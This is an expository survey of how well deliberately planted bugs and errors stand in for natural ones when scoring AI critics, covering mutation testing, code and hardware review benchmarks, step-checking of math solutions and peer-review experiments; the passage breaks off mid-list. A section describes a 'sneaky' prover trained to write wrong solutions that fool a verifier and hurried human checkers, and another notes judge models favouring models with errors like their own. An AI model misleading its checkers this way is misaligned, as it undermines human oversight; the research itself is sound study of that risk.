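Programs now often contain code by both people and models. Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026), in *Tricky²*, built a collection for studying how the two kinds of error interact. They started with 3,043 buggy programs that people had submitted to programming competitions, in C++, Python and Java, and 1,361 corrected ones. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model whose weights OpenAI has published, each added one bug to every program in both groups. That gives

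3,043 human-only + 2 × 3,043 mixed + 2 × 1,361 model-only = 11,851 programs.

Under the prompt, each model had to add one new bug from a list of five types (input and output, variables and data, logic and conditions, loops, and functions), preserve the human bugs, leave comments and formatting alone, and report the type and position of its own bug. Granger and colleagues chart how often the models chose each type across the 8,808 programs with planted bugs, but they leave out the human bugs, so the chart doesn't show whether the human or model bugs are more varied.

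The altered programs were checked only to make sure they had valid syntax or compiled, so anyone scoring critics on the collection should first confirm the bugs with the supplied test cases.

In a small trial, a model tried to identify the origin of 135 of the more complex programs, locate their errors and repair them. It repaired the human-only and model-only programs more often than the mixed ones, and it repaired none of the mixed C++ programs. Granger and colleagues suggest that human and model bugs interact in ways that make repair harder. But a mixed program has at least two bugs, so it could be harder to repair even if they don't interact. A model that fixed each of two bugs half the time, independently, would fix both only a quarter of the time. A fairer control would add a second human bug to the human-only programs.

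The trial offers little evidence about detection, because Granger and colleagues compare the types of error that the model named with the recorded types, which doesn't show how many bugs of each origin the model found. The collection also compares planted model errors with natural human errors. Granger and colleagues say that natural model errors would have been more realistic, but that it is seldom possible to tell which code in a project came from a model.

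### Subtlety

The subtlety of a planted error probably depends more on the instructions and filters than on whether a person or a model inserts it. Researchers can hold a model to the same filter that OpenAI's contractors faced. Without such a filter, inserters tend to make small changes. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), a study of 917 students who worked with AI-written code, the injected bugs were typically small and local, and most resembled plausible near misses. A small change can still be easy to spot, as when a function adds two numbers that it should obviously multiply.

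Model inserters can also make a task harder by planting more bugs instead of subtler ones. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, had an agent plant bugs in projects that train machine-learning models, and controlled difficulty by how many files and lines the agent had to change. Across 22 projects, the best solver's success rate fell from 95% in the easiest tier, with one bug per project, to 9% in the hardest, with about fifty. A solver that repaired each bug 95% of the time, independently, would repair all fifty only about 8% of the time, so the drop is about what one would expect if the bugs had become more numerous but no subtler. A critic scored on each bug separately might find the fifty-bug projects no harder, apart from the extra reading.

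### Cost

Models can plant errors more cheaply than people can. Pham and colleagues' system produced 21,804 rewrites in 120 hours on a machine with 48 processor cores, and 9,459 of them passed its checks. That is one usable bug every 46 seconds, though running the model also costs money. The model doesn't need to be large. About 57% of the rewrites were usable whether the model had 3 billion or 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but only 9% were usable with half a billion.

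Figures for how long people take to plant bugs are hard to find. If planting and describing a bug took half an hour, 9,459 bugs would take one person about 4,700 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The person would also supply a reference bug each time, which rewriting by a model does not. The low cost of using models makes large test sets possible. Larger sets narrow the interval around a critic's score, but they do not correct a mixture of errors that differs from the natural one.

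### Shared blind spots

Whoever plants an error on purpose must know that it is an error. The tampered function described earlier returned `[[]] * n`, which is the same empty list repeated *n* times. A model that didn't understand this quirk of Python would not plant the bug deliberately. A similar model acting as critic would overlook the bug in other people's code, and a test built from the first model's errors would never reveal the gap.

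If a model plants only errors that its own family can recognise, scoring critics on those errors could reverse their ranking. Suppose that critic C comes from the same family as the inserter, and that this family cannot recognise a fifth of natural errors. C finds 75% of the errors its family can recognise and none of the others. Critic D comes from another family and finds 70% of every kind. C then scores 75% on the planted errors and 60% on natural errors, while D scores 70% on both.

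The argument assumes that models overlook the same things, and several studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

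Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allowed for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure is

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>),

where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often two models agree and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. For example, take two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is about 0.42. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Across 130 models, κ was higher among the more capable ones.

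The same study shows that shared errors can mislead a model that checks other models' work. Nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a judge can mark a wrong answer as correct because it would have given the same answer.

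Pairs of models vary widely around these averages. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) repeatedly tested four pairs on difficult science questions. In comparisons where at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair and 2.1% for another. The choice of inserter and critic therefore matters a good deal. But all these studies used multiple-choice questions or questions with checkable answers, and a model that answers a question wrongly may still notice the mistake when it reads a solution.

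Song's experiment is closer to the case of planted errors. Its logs list Claude Opus 4.6 as the generator of the 30 flawed pieces of work. If models had a large advantage in catching errors planted by their own family, Claude should have been unusually good at critiquing this work. But its reviews in fresh sessions scored no better than those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and both models missed most of the errors.

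Song also found some sign that blind spots differ between models. When two Claude reviews were compared, 52% of the errors found by either were found by both. When a Claude review was compared with one by another company's model, the overlap was 37% to 46%. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together matched 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so its lead over the Claude pair may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from different blind spots. Some of the Claude records are unverified.

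The shared-blind-spot argument largely does not apply to unintended errors, because a model can make an error without recognising it. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the model that wrote Pham and colleagues' bugs, later tried three times to repair each one. It succeeded in 10.6% of attempts, even with the output of the failed tests. In a separate test, it repaired 17.3% of real bugs from a public collection. The two sets of bugs differ in other ways, but the model clearly had trouble repairing its own mistakes.

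People, too, plant only errors they understand, so a contractor who had never seen the repeated-list problem could not have planted it on purpose. People also share blind spots. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats that experiment with 23 models to test whether their programs also share defects.

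The score depends on whether the inserter and the critic overlook the same kinds of error, and people and models seem to overlook only some of the same kinds. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the best model caught most of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which it could not have done if it overlooked the same things as people. People and models can therefore each plant some errors that the other would not recognise. Errors that neither recognises will be missing from both planted sets.

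### The missing comparison

A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study in which people and models planted errors in the same work and the same critics reviewed both sets. Scores from existing tests can't be compared directly, because OpenAI's contractors and the models that planted errors in most other studies worked on different material, under different rules, and different critics reviewed their errors. If a critic scored 80% on one set and 60% on the other, it would be unclear how much of the difference was due to who planted the errors.

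A direct test would give people and models the same correct programs, instructions and number of attempts to get a bug past a filter. Several critics from different families would then review every program, along with known natural errors in similar code. The 1,361 corrected programs in *Tricky²* would be a convenient start, since each comes with tests and GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b have already planted bugs in them. Until somebody runs such a test, any claim that bugs planted by people give a more accurate score than bugs planted by models, or the reverse, rests on inference. Researchers who use both sources should report the two scores separately, because a combined score would hide any change in a critic's ranking between them.

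## Are planted bugs as hard to find as natural ones?

Software testers studied this question long before anyone used language models as critics, because they also use planted bugs, which they call mutants, to score test suites. The share of mutants that a suite catches is its mutation score, which corresponds to a critic's recall. Testers want to know whether a suite that catches 75% of mutants also catches about 75% of natural bugs. If it doesn't, they at least want suites with higher mutation scores to catch more natural bugs.

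Testing is an imperfect comparison for critics because a test runs the program, so it can expose a bug that looks like correct code to a reader. But the studies of testing are older and larger than any on critics, and testing researchers ran into problems that researchers studying critics are now meeting.

### Mutants and real faults in test suites

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with natural and planted faults in eight C programs. The largest, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 faults that people had found during testing and use. The other seven were 137 to 513 lines long. Ten people had planted 132 faults in them, trying to make the faults as realistic as possible.

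The researchers made mutants of all eight programs with the usual mechanical rules. For each program, they drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests and calculated the share of mutants and of faults that each suite caught. On Space, the average suite caught 75% of the mutants and 77% of the natural faults. On the other seven programs, the share of planted faults caught was 6 to 34 percentage points lower than the share of mutants caught.

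Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants were a good substitute for natural faults, and that faults planted by people were too hard to detect. An average natural fault in the program Space made 14% of the available tests fail, compared with 3.5% for an average planted fault in the other programs. This difference probably has more to do with how the planted faults were selected than with people having planted them. The people who built the collection threw out about 38% of the original suggestions because too many tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch. The finding on mutants rests on a single program, as the researchers acknowledge.

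### Do better test suites catch more natural bugs?

Even when the averages are equal, the suite with the higher mutation score may not be better at catching natural bugs. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested whether it is, using five Java programs with 321,000 lines of code. From 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, they kept 357 in which a test exposed the bug and they could separate the fix from unrelated edits. They then put each bug back into the repaired program. They also made 230,000 mutants.

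Their first measure was coupling. A natural bug is coupled to a set of mutants if a test that catches the mutants also catches the bug. For example, a test that compares the whole output of `moving_average` for the list 2, 4, 6, 8 catches both the missing `+ 1` and the mutant that changes `start + width` to `start - width`. For each natural bug, Just and colleagues compared two sets of developers' tests that differed only in the test that exposed the bug, and checked whether that test also caught additional mutants.

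They found that 73% of the natural bugs were coupled to mutants made by common rules, and that another 10% would have needed new or stronger rules. The remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants. This group might include functions that solve the wrong problem, which no small edit to a correct function would produce. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more natural bugs, even after the researchers controlled for how much of the code each suite ran.

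A later study of almost 15 million mutants, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), also found evidence of coupling. It examined past fixes of serious bugs and concluded that a mutation tool would have shown developers an uncaught mutant in the change that introduced the bug. Writing a test for that mutant could have prevented the bug.

The main dispute is about the number of tests. A suite of 500 tests will usually catch more mutants and more natural bugs than a suite of 50, so the two scores can rise together even if mutation scores add no information beyond the suite's size. Mike Papadakis and colleagues examined this in 2018 on a large collection of bugs. According to *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), they found that the correlation between mutation scores and detection of real faults is weak when suite size is held constant.

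One reply is that random suites of equal size are too similar for any score to separate them. In the experiment on Space, half of the 5,000 suites caught between 74% and 77% of the mutants. With differences this small, one would expect a weak correlation whether or not mutants are realistic.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) compared mutation scores with detection of real bugs for suites of the same size. Among suites written by a single model, the correlation was weak. Between models, using each model's average results, it was about 0.70 for suites of three or five tests, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A normalised version of the mutation score correlated much less strongly, at 0.35 and 0.39, and neither figure was statistically significant.

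Critics, too, are usually scored to compare models, so the figure of 0.70 is encouraging. But it may only mean that strong models write better tests of every kind. In that case, mutants could distinguish a strong critic from a weak one but be little help in choosing between two strong ones.

### Mutants written by language models

Rule-based tools produce many mutants that are trivial or behave exactly like the original program. Language models can do better, especially if they see the tests that the mutants have to pass. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, 2026) compared models with mutmut, a rule-based tool for Python, and used a larger set of tests to check whether mutants that survived the original tests were real bugs. In two comparisons, mutmut's success rates were 4.4% and 5.7%. A model that saw only the code reached 12.2% and 23.0%, and a model that also saw the tests did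 far better.

This is useful to someone who wants to improve a test suite. But a model that looks for gaps in the tests selects hard bugs, so its mutants may be harder to catch than natural bugs. The people who planted faults in the seven small C programs selected hard bugs in much the same way.

Showing a model real bugs is another way to make its imitations more natural. Eslamloo and Roy (2026), in *RXSynth*, collected 170 real Java bugs that could crash a program, each with its fix, and had a model write similar pairs of faulty and repaired code. The 4,275 pairs that passed their checks were structurally close to the real ones. However, the model shortened examples of more than about 20 statements and left out much of the incidental code around the bug, so a critic has less irrelevant code to search.

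Natural bugs can have giveaways too. Fixes often add code, such as a check for a missing value, so the faulty version of a function is often the shorter one. Eslamloo and Roy showed critics both versions of real functions and asked which was faulty. Always choosing the shorter one would have been right about 85% of the time, but two models trained on imitation bugs scored only 70% and 75%. On the 36 pairs in which the fix did not add length, the trained models did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still right more than 94% of the time. A test that shows both versions may therefore reward a critic for noticing length, even if every bug in it is natural.

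### The same hardware designs with both kinds of bug

The best-controlled comparison so far is Mahmud's test of hardware review. It used 42 small Verilog designs, each with a correct version, a mutant of it, and a faulty version that a language model had written by mistake. The mutants came from small edits, such as replacing an operator or swapping the two outcomes of a condition. Twelve models judged each version separately and could not run the code.

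| | Natural bugs | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed by all twelve models | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Bugs missed without Llama 3.3 70B | 19 of 462 (4.1%) | 5 of 462 (1.1%) |
| Correct designs rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The twelve models missed natural bugs about three times as often as mutants. Ten of them missed more natural bugs than mutants, GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no natural bugs. Mahmud suggests that a mutant shows up as one odd symbol in otherwise sensible code, while a model's own mistake is part of code that it wrote to look right.

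Both columns use the same correct designs, so their false alarm rates should match. They nearly do, but individual models changed their verdicts. o4-mini rejected six of the 42 correct designs in one round and three in the other. Except for Llama, no model missed many more natural bugs than that, and no model's difference in overall accuracy was statistically significant after Mahmud corrected for twelve comparisons.

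The combined results are significant (p < 0.001), but the test assumes that the 504 verdicts are independent, and they cover only 42 designs. A single deceptive bug that fooled six models would count as six misses. The direction of the difference is fairly convincing, but its size is uncertain.

The size of the gap also depends on the kinds of mutant. In the full set of 50, the models missed 10 of 600 mutants, and six of those misses came from designs in which the edit swapped the outcomes of a condition. The models missed 5% of these mutants, close to the rate for natural bugs, and less than 1% of the others. Mahmud could have made the mutants look almost as hard to find as the natural bugs by using only this kind of edit.

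The natural bugs on the 42 designs all came from one family of models, Qwen2.5-Coder. Engineers planted some of the benchmark's other bugs by hand, but none were in designs that also had a mutant. So the experiment can't show whether mistakes by people, or by newer models, are harder to find than mutants.

The models caught 98% of mutants and 94% of natural bugs, so using mutants overstates recall modestly. The error is larger in terms of missed bugs, because a team that expected 18 misses in every 1,000 faulty designs would get 56. Llama was the weakest critic on both mutants and natural bugs, but the mutants were too easy to rank the other eleven models. Each of those missed at most one mutant, while their misses on natural bugs ranged from none to three.

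#### False bugs and accidental catches

Errors in the labels can make natural bugs look harder to find than they are. Mahmud's simulation wrongly failed six correct designs. Three of them contained time delays. In the other three, the simulator flagged the output at the start, before the design had settled. All twelve models correctly accepted one of these, which copies its input to its output, but each was scored as having missed a bug.

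The false bugs also made most models appear to miss 30–50% of the bugs from a specially trained version of the Qwen generator. All of those misses were on the three designs with delays, and once Mahmud removed those designs, nine of the twelve models missed none of that generator's bugs. Mahmud found the problem after seeing the verdicts, and removing awkward cases at that stage can bias a result. But the removal made natural bugs look easier to find, so it can't explain why the models missed more natural bugs than mutants.

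Mahmud checked how often critics had rejected a faulty design for the wrong reason. Two models reviewed the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections in the main set of 114 designs, and a third settled disagreements. They classed 94% of the explanations as identifying the real fault. A person then checked the 50 explanations that the models had classed as false claims and confirmed 48. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected a design that reset at the wrong time, but both explanations cited a legal piece of Verilog as the fault and didn't mention the reset.

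Llama rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Mahmud did not check explanations for the mutants, so it isn't clear how natural and planted bugs would compare if accidental catches did not count. For critics that reject many designs, accidental catches probably hide part of the difference. GPT-4.1 caught 41 of the 42 bugs in each set, but it also rejected more than 40% of the correct designs.

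### A much larger gap in code review

Kumar and colleagues found that critics did far worse on natural bugs than on planted ones. They planted 100 bugs by applying 13 rules to eight code templates, for example by removing a check for missing values or storing a password in the code. They then added 50 pull requests that had fixed real bugs in open-source projects. The table shows each model's F1, which combines precision and recall.

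| Model | Planted bugs | Real pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 0.066 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.804 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.050 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.774 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.753 | 0.038 |

The researchers take this as a warning about tests based on planted bugs and recommend reporting the two kinds of result separately. The advice is sensible, but the table doesn't measure the effect of naturalness alone. The typical planted change was 5 lines long and the typical real one was 117, so the models had over twenty times as much to read in the real changes.

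Kumar and colleagues consider length the most important factor, and F1 was at least 0.657 for changes under 50 lines and at most 0.070 for longer ones. But no planted change exceeded 40 lines, and the group sizes imply that only two of the real ones were under 50. Nearly all the short changes were therefore planted and all the long ones were real, so we can't tell from these data whether length or naturalness explains the difference in F1.

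The labels are a bigger problem. A program, rather than a human reader, identified the bugs in the real pull requests. It marked every place where the fix had removed or changed code as a bug, although the pull requests also contained reformatting and other unrelated edits. Haiku's hits and misses add up to 336 labels. If each planted change had one label, the 50 real pull requests averaged nearly five each. Haiku made an average of two comments on each real pull request, so its recall there could not have been much above 40% even if every comment had matched a different label. GLM made only about five comments in total on the 50.

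The models also seem to have been reading the fixes, and a critic has good reason not to report a bug it sees being repaired.

Haiku scored much higher on natural bugs when the labels were better. Kumar and colleagues also ran it on the Martian Code Review Benchmark, which has 50 real pull requests with a list of expected comments chosen by people. Haiku's F1 there was 0.364, more than five times its score on the automatically labelled pull requests. The projects and the judge also differed, so labels may not explain the whole improvement. Both sets contained natural bugs, so naturalness can't explain it.

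Some of the paper's numbers can't be right. One table combines Haiku's findings with another model's, keeping everything that either reported. The combined recall should be at least as high as Haiku's own 0.293, but the table gives 0.226 for Haiku and Sonnet together, and less for the other pairs. Haiku's correct findings also total 61 in the breakdown by programming language but 92 in the main results. Because of these errors and the labelling problem, the study is weak evidence that planted bugs are easier to find, and it can't be used to estimate how much easier.

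### Planted errors in answers from a database

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system that turns a question into a database query and writes an answer from the result. A separate set of checks acts as the critic and scores each answer. The system then shows the answer, shows it with a warning or withholds it. Some checks use fixed rules, for example to test whether the tables in the query exist. Others use a language model to judge things like whether the answer covers the whole question.

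GPT-5.1 answered about 1,500 questions, and another model judged 27% of the answers wrong. The researchers also took correct answers and planted eight kinds of error in them, 60 of each. If the error changed the query, they ran the altered query and had the model rewrite its answer to match the faulty result. Rule-based checks caught every error of the four kinds they were designed for, including an invented table and a number that appeared nowhere in the results. The next table shows the other four kinds, which a model had to judge, alongside the natural errors.

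| Error | Faulty answers withheld | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: wrong time period | 90.0% | 41.7% |
| Planted: wrong calculation | 75.0% | 38.3% |
| Planted: answers a different question | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| Planted: answers part of the question | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| Natural | 43.7% | 35.7% |

For planted errors, the last column shows how often the system withheld the version without the error. Planting an error raised the share withheld by 37 to 48 percentage points. For natural errors, the system withheld wrong answers only 8 points more often than correct ones, so its score was nearly useless for identifying wrong answers.

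A model labelled the natural errors, and a rebuilt version of the labelling system later changed 114 answers from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Even if all 114 were correct and the system had withheld them at its usual rate for correct answers, it would have withheld only about 47% of the remaining wrong answers, far below the rate for any kind of planted error. Mislabelling is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

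The better explanation is that the planted errors came from the same list as the checks. GPT-5.1 rarely invents a table, so catching every invented table does little to improve the system. Answers that the model judge flagged as misreading the question were right only 32.5% of the time, but the judge seldom flagged this error. GPT-5.1's natural errors were mostly ones that the checks did not look for or did not recognise.

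Venkat and Anjali found that a simpler signal, agreement among five generated answers to the same question, was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But a model can misread a question the same way all five times, and agreement then makes the mistake look more reliable.

### Why some planted bugs are harder

Planted errors were easier to find than natural ones in the hardware designs and the database answers. In OpenAI's tests of CriticGPT, however, people had more trouble with the planted bugs than with the natural ones, and the faults planted in the seven small C programs were harder to find than mutants. These results are compatible because the researchers selected the errors differently.

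OpenAI's contractors had to plant bugs that a model sometimes missed, and the people who assembled the C programs discarded the easy faults. Nobody filtered Mahmud's mutants or the database errors for difficulty. The natural bugs were also found in different ways. A rater had already noticed OpenAI's, while simulation failures revealed Mahmud's, whether or not a reader would have spotted them.

A small example shows how much selection can affect a score. Suppose a program contains 1,000 natural bugs, half of them easy to notice and half hard. Reviewers find 80% of the easy bugs and 20% of the hard ones, so the known bugs are 400 easy ones and 100 hard ones. Critic E finds 95% of easy bugs and 30% of hard ones, while critic F finds 85% and 50%.

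Researchers also build two sets of planted bugs. One contains 500 mutants, 90% of them easy. For the other, an inserter makes 500 easy and 500 hard bugs, and keeps those that an older model misses at least once in three attempts. If the older model catches 90% of easy bugs and 40% of hard ones on each attempt, about 136 easy bugs and 468 hard ones remain.

| Set of bugs | Easy | Hard | Found by E | Found by F |
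|---|---|---|---|---|
| All natural bugs | 500 | 500 | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| Known natural bugs | 400 | 100 | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| Mutants | 450 | 50 | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| Planted bugs that pass the filter | 136 | 468 | 44.6% | 57.9% |

Critic F is better at finding the bugs that are actually in the program, but E scores higher on the known natural bugs and the mutants. The filtered planted bugs give the correct ranking but percentages that are much too low. A researcher who compared only the second and fourth rows would conclude that planted bugs are harder to find than natural ones, and one who compared only the second and third would conclude the opposite.

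The filtered set ranks the critics correctly here because F is better at finding hard bugs, and the filter keeps many of those. If most natural bugs were easy, E would be the better critic and the filtered set would wrongly favour F.

The example also assumes that reviewers and critics have trouble with the same bugs. If a bug's difficulty for reviewers were unrelated to its difficulty for critics, the known natural bugs would be a fair sample of the rest. All ten models in Yang and colleagues' code-review benchmark did worse on bugs that reviewers had missed, which suggests some overlap.

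Using tests to find natural bugs, as Mahmud did, avoids favouring bugs that readers notice easily. But tests also favour some bugs, because they find only those that affect the behaviour they check. Just and colleagues could reproduce the bug with a test for only 437 of the 836 fixes whose code they could compile.

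## Does the method work for mathematical solutions and scientific papers?

After planting a bug in a program, one can usually run the program to check that the edit broke something. A mathematical solution may have a known final answer to check against, but a scientific paper rarely has anything similar. Researchers have still planted errors in both, and medical journals were testing their human reviewers this way in the 1990s.

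### Planting an error in one step of a solution

Suppose that a tank holds 240 litres. A pump removes 15 litres a minute for 6 minutes, and a worker divides what remains equally among 5 barrels. A correct solution has three steps:

1. The pump removes 15 × 6 = 90 litres.
2. That leaves 240 − 90 = 150 litres.
3. Each barrel receives 150 / 5 = 30 litres.

An inserter changes the 90 in step 1 to 80. If she leaves the other steps alone, step 2 still subtracts 90, and a critic can spot the mismatch without doing any multiplication. People who make this mistake also don't normally use the right number afterward. If she rewrites the later steps, the solution continues with 240 − 80 = 160 and 160 / 5 = 32. This looks far more like a natural error, and the wrong final answer confirms that the edit damaged the solution.

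Rewriting the later steps to follow from the planted error makes them hard to label, though, because their arithmetic is right but their results are wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider the correctness of such steps debatable, so in *ProcessBench* they ask the critic only for the earliest wrong step. The inserter could instead cut the solution off after her error, but then a critic could get full marks by always naming the last step.

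### Planted and natural step errors

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) started with solutions that people had marked as correct throughout. GPT-4o then rewrote each one to contain a particular kind of error, such as a step that contradicts another step, a false statement made confidently, or a missing condition. There are eight kinds, though one of them, the redundant step, leaves the answer correct. A ninth group contains alternative correct solutions. The 6,216 items average 13.4 steps each, of which about two are wrong. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged just over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, so several hundred items in the full set may be mislabeled.

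*ProcessBench* contains natural errors. Twelve open models solved problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads, and experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest wrong step in each solution. Up to five experts read each solution, stopping once three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed, leaving 3,400. The discarded solutions probably include some of the subtlest errors, so this set, like other collections of known natural errors, is biased towards errors that are easier to find.

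Even when the final answer was correct, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of solutions to the hardest set. A final answer is therefore a much weaker oracle than a good test suite.

Both benchmarks cover general language models instructed to check each step and process reward models, which score each step without an explanation. The next table shows eight critics that appear in both benchmarks.

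| Critic | Type | Planted errors (PRMScore) | Natural errors (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | General model | 68.8 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | General model | 66.8 | 61.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 65.1 | 42.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | General model | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | Process reward model | 61.1 | 36.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Process reward model | 54.4 | 28.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Process reward model | 54.2 | 26.6 |
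| Math-Shepherd-7B | Process reward model | 47.0 | 31.5 |

The two scores measure different things, so only the critics' rankings can be compared. PRMScore combines how well a critic labels wrong steps with how well it labels correct ones, and random guessing scores 50. The F1 here combines the share of faulty solutions in which the critic identifies the exact step with the error and the share of correct solutions it accepts.

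o1-mini leads on both, although its PRMScore comes from a subset of 394 items. Of the 28 possible pairs of critics, 24 are in the same order on both benchmarks. Planted errors therefore separate strong critics from weak ones here, but they are less reliable for critics that are close together. QwQ, for example, beats GPT-4o by almost ten points on natural errors and trails it on planted ones.

The largest reversal is between QwQ and Skywork-PRM-7B. Harder problems don't explain it, because QwQ also leads by 78.7 to 53.6 on the part of *ProcessBench* that uses the same family of problems as *PRMBench*. The scoring rule may explain some of it, because a critic that wrongly flags one early step fails the whole solution under the F1 rule but gets only one step wrong under *PRMBench*'s rule. The Skywork figure is also in some doubt, because another table in *PRMBench* gives what appears to be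 the same model a PRMScore of 36.2 and shows it accepting only 30% of correct steps. With that score, the reversal disappears, but the 7B model falls behind the smaller Skywork model and the number of pairs in the same order drops to 21.

Song and colleagues also tested whether a high PRMScore predicts skill at a practical task, picking the best of eight solutions that a model wrote to each problem. Across seven process reward models, this skill was almost uncorrelated with PRMScore (−0.05). Math-Shepherd, which had the lowest PRMScore, was second best at picking. The researchers take this as a sign that process reward models can choose right answers while missing faulty steps. But the seven models were almost equally good at picking, with averages between 72.7% and 75.1%, so chance could have decided their order.

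The general models in the table are long out of date, so the scores are more useful for comparing the benchmarks than for judging today's critics. Researchers still use *ProcessBench* to test process reward models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reported that a new training method improved on an ordinary supervised model by 9.2%, but that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM remained the strongest overall. The largest Qwen2.5-Math-PRM model also has the highest PRMScore of any process reward model, at 68.2, so the same model leads this group on both planted and natural errors. Its advantage seems to come from a large supply of step-by-step labels.

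### A model trained to write convincing wrong solutions

GPT-4o planted the errors in *PRMBench* in response to a prompt. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained a model to produce errors by rewarding it for them. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to estimate whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions and earned a high reward when the verifier rated them highly, for correct solutions in the "helpful" role and for wrong ones in the "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the prover's solutions and repeated the cycle.

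The training was meant to make correct solutions easier to check, and the sneaky prover was included to keep the verifier robust. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under a time limit became more accurate on the helpful prover's work and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The sneaky prover never trained against people, so whatever made its errors convincing to a small model also convinced hurried human readers.

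The sneaky prover has an unusual advantage as a tampering model because the answer key decides whether a solution is wrong, so the prover doesn't have to understand its own error. It can therefore produce errors that a deliberate inserter would leave out, since an inserter must recognise a mistake to plant it. But the prover writes each solution from scratch, so there is no matching correct version and no reference description of the error, and somebody still has to find the faulty step.

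The reward also selects for persuasive errors, whereas a student who multiplies 15 by 6 and gets 80 is not trying to convince anyone. A critic's recall on sneaky solutions is therefore better evidence of how it performs against an adversary than of how many ordinary mistakes it would catch. That is useful to anyone worried that a capable model might mislead its checkers, but it could badly understate the critic's recall on homework.

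### Journals that tested their reviewers

In three experiments at medical journals, researchers sent reviewers manuscripts with deliberate errors. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added weaknesses to a paper the *BMJ* had already accepted (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*). Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal (*Who Reviews the Reviewers?*). Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers each (*What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*).

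| Experiment | Errors planted | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 weaknesses | About 2 |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major, 13 minor | About a third of the major errors |
| Schroter and colleagues | 9 major, 5 minor in each paper | 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 of the major errors |

Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number of weaknesses they found, and training made only a small difference. In the migraine study, 68% of reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

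These figures probably understate what the reviewers could have found. Editors want to know whether to publish, so a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to look for a third. But in both the migraine study and the 2008 experiment, reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than the others, so those who missed more errors were also more likely to let a bad paper through.

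### Breaking the argument of a paper

Tests of language models as reviewers mostly plant a different kind of error. The medical journals planted flaws of method, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, instead broke the links between a paper's results, the conclusions that rest on them, and the finding that sums up the conclusions. A language model extracted these links from each of 133 accepted papers on AI, then edited the text in up to three ways:

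- **Finding.** The model overstated what the conclusions supported. It might turn a correlation into a cause, reverse the direction of a cause, or drop a condition.
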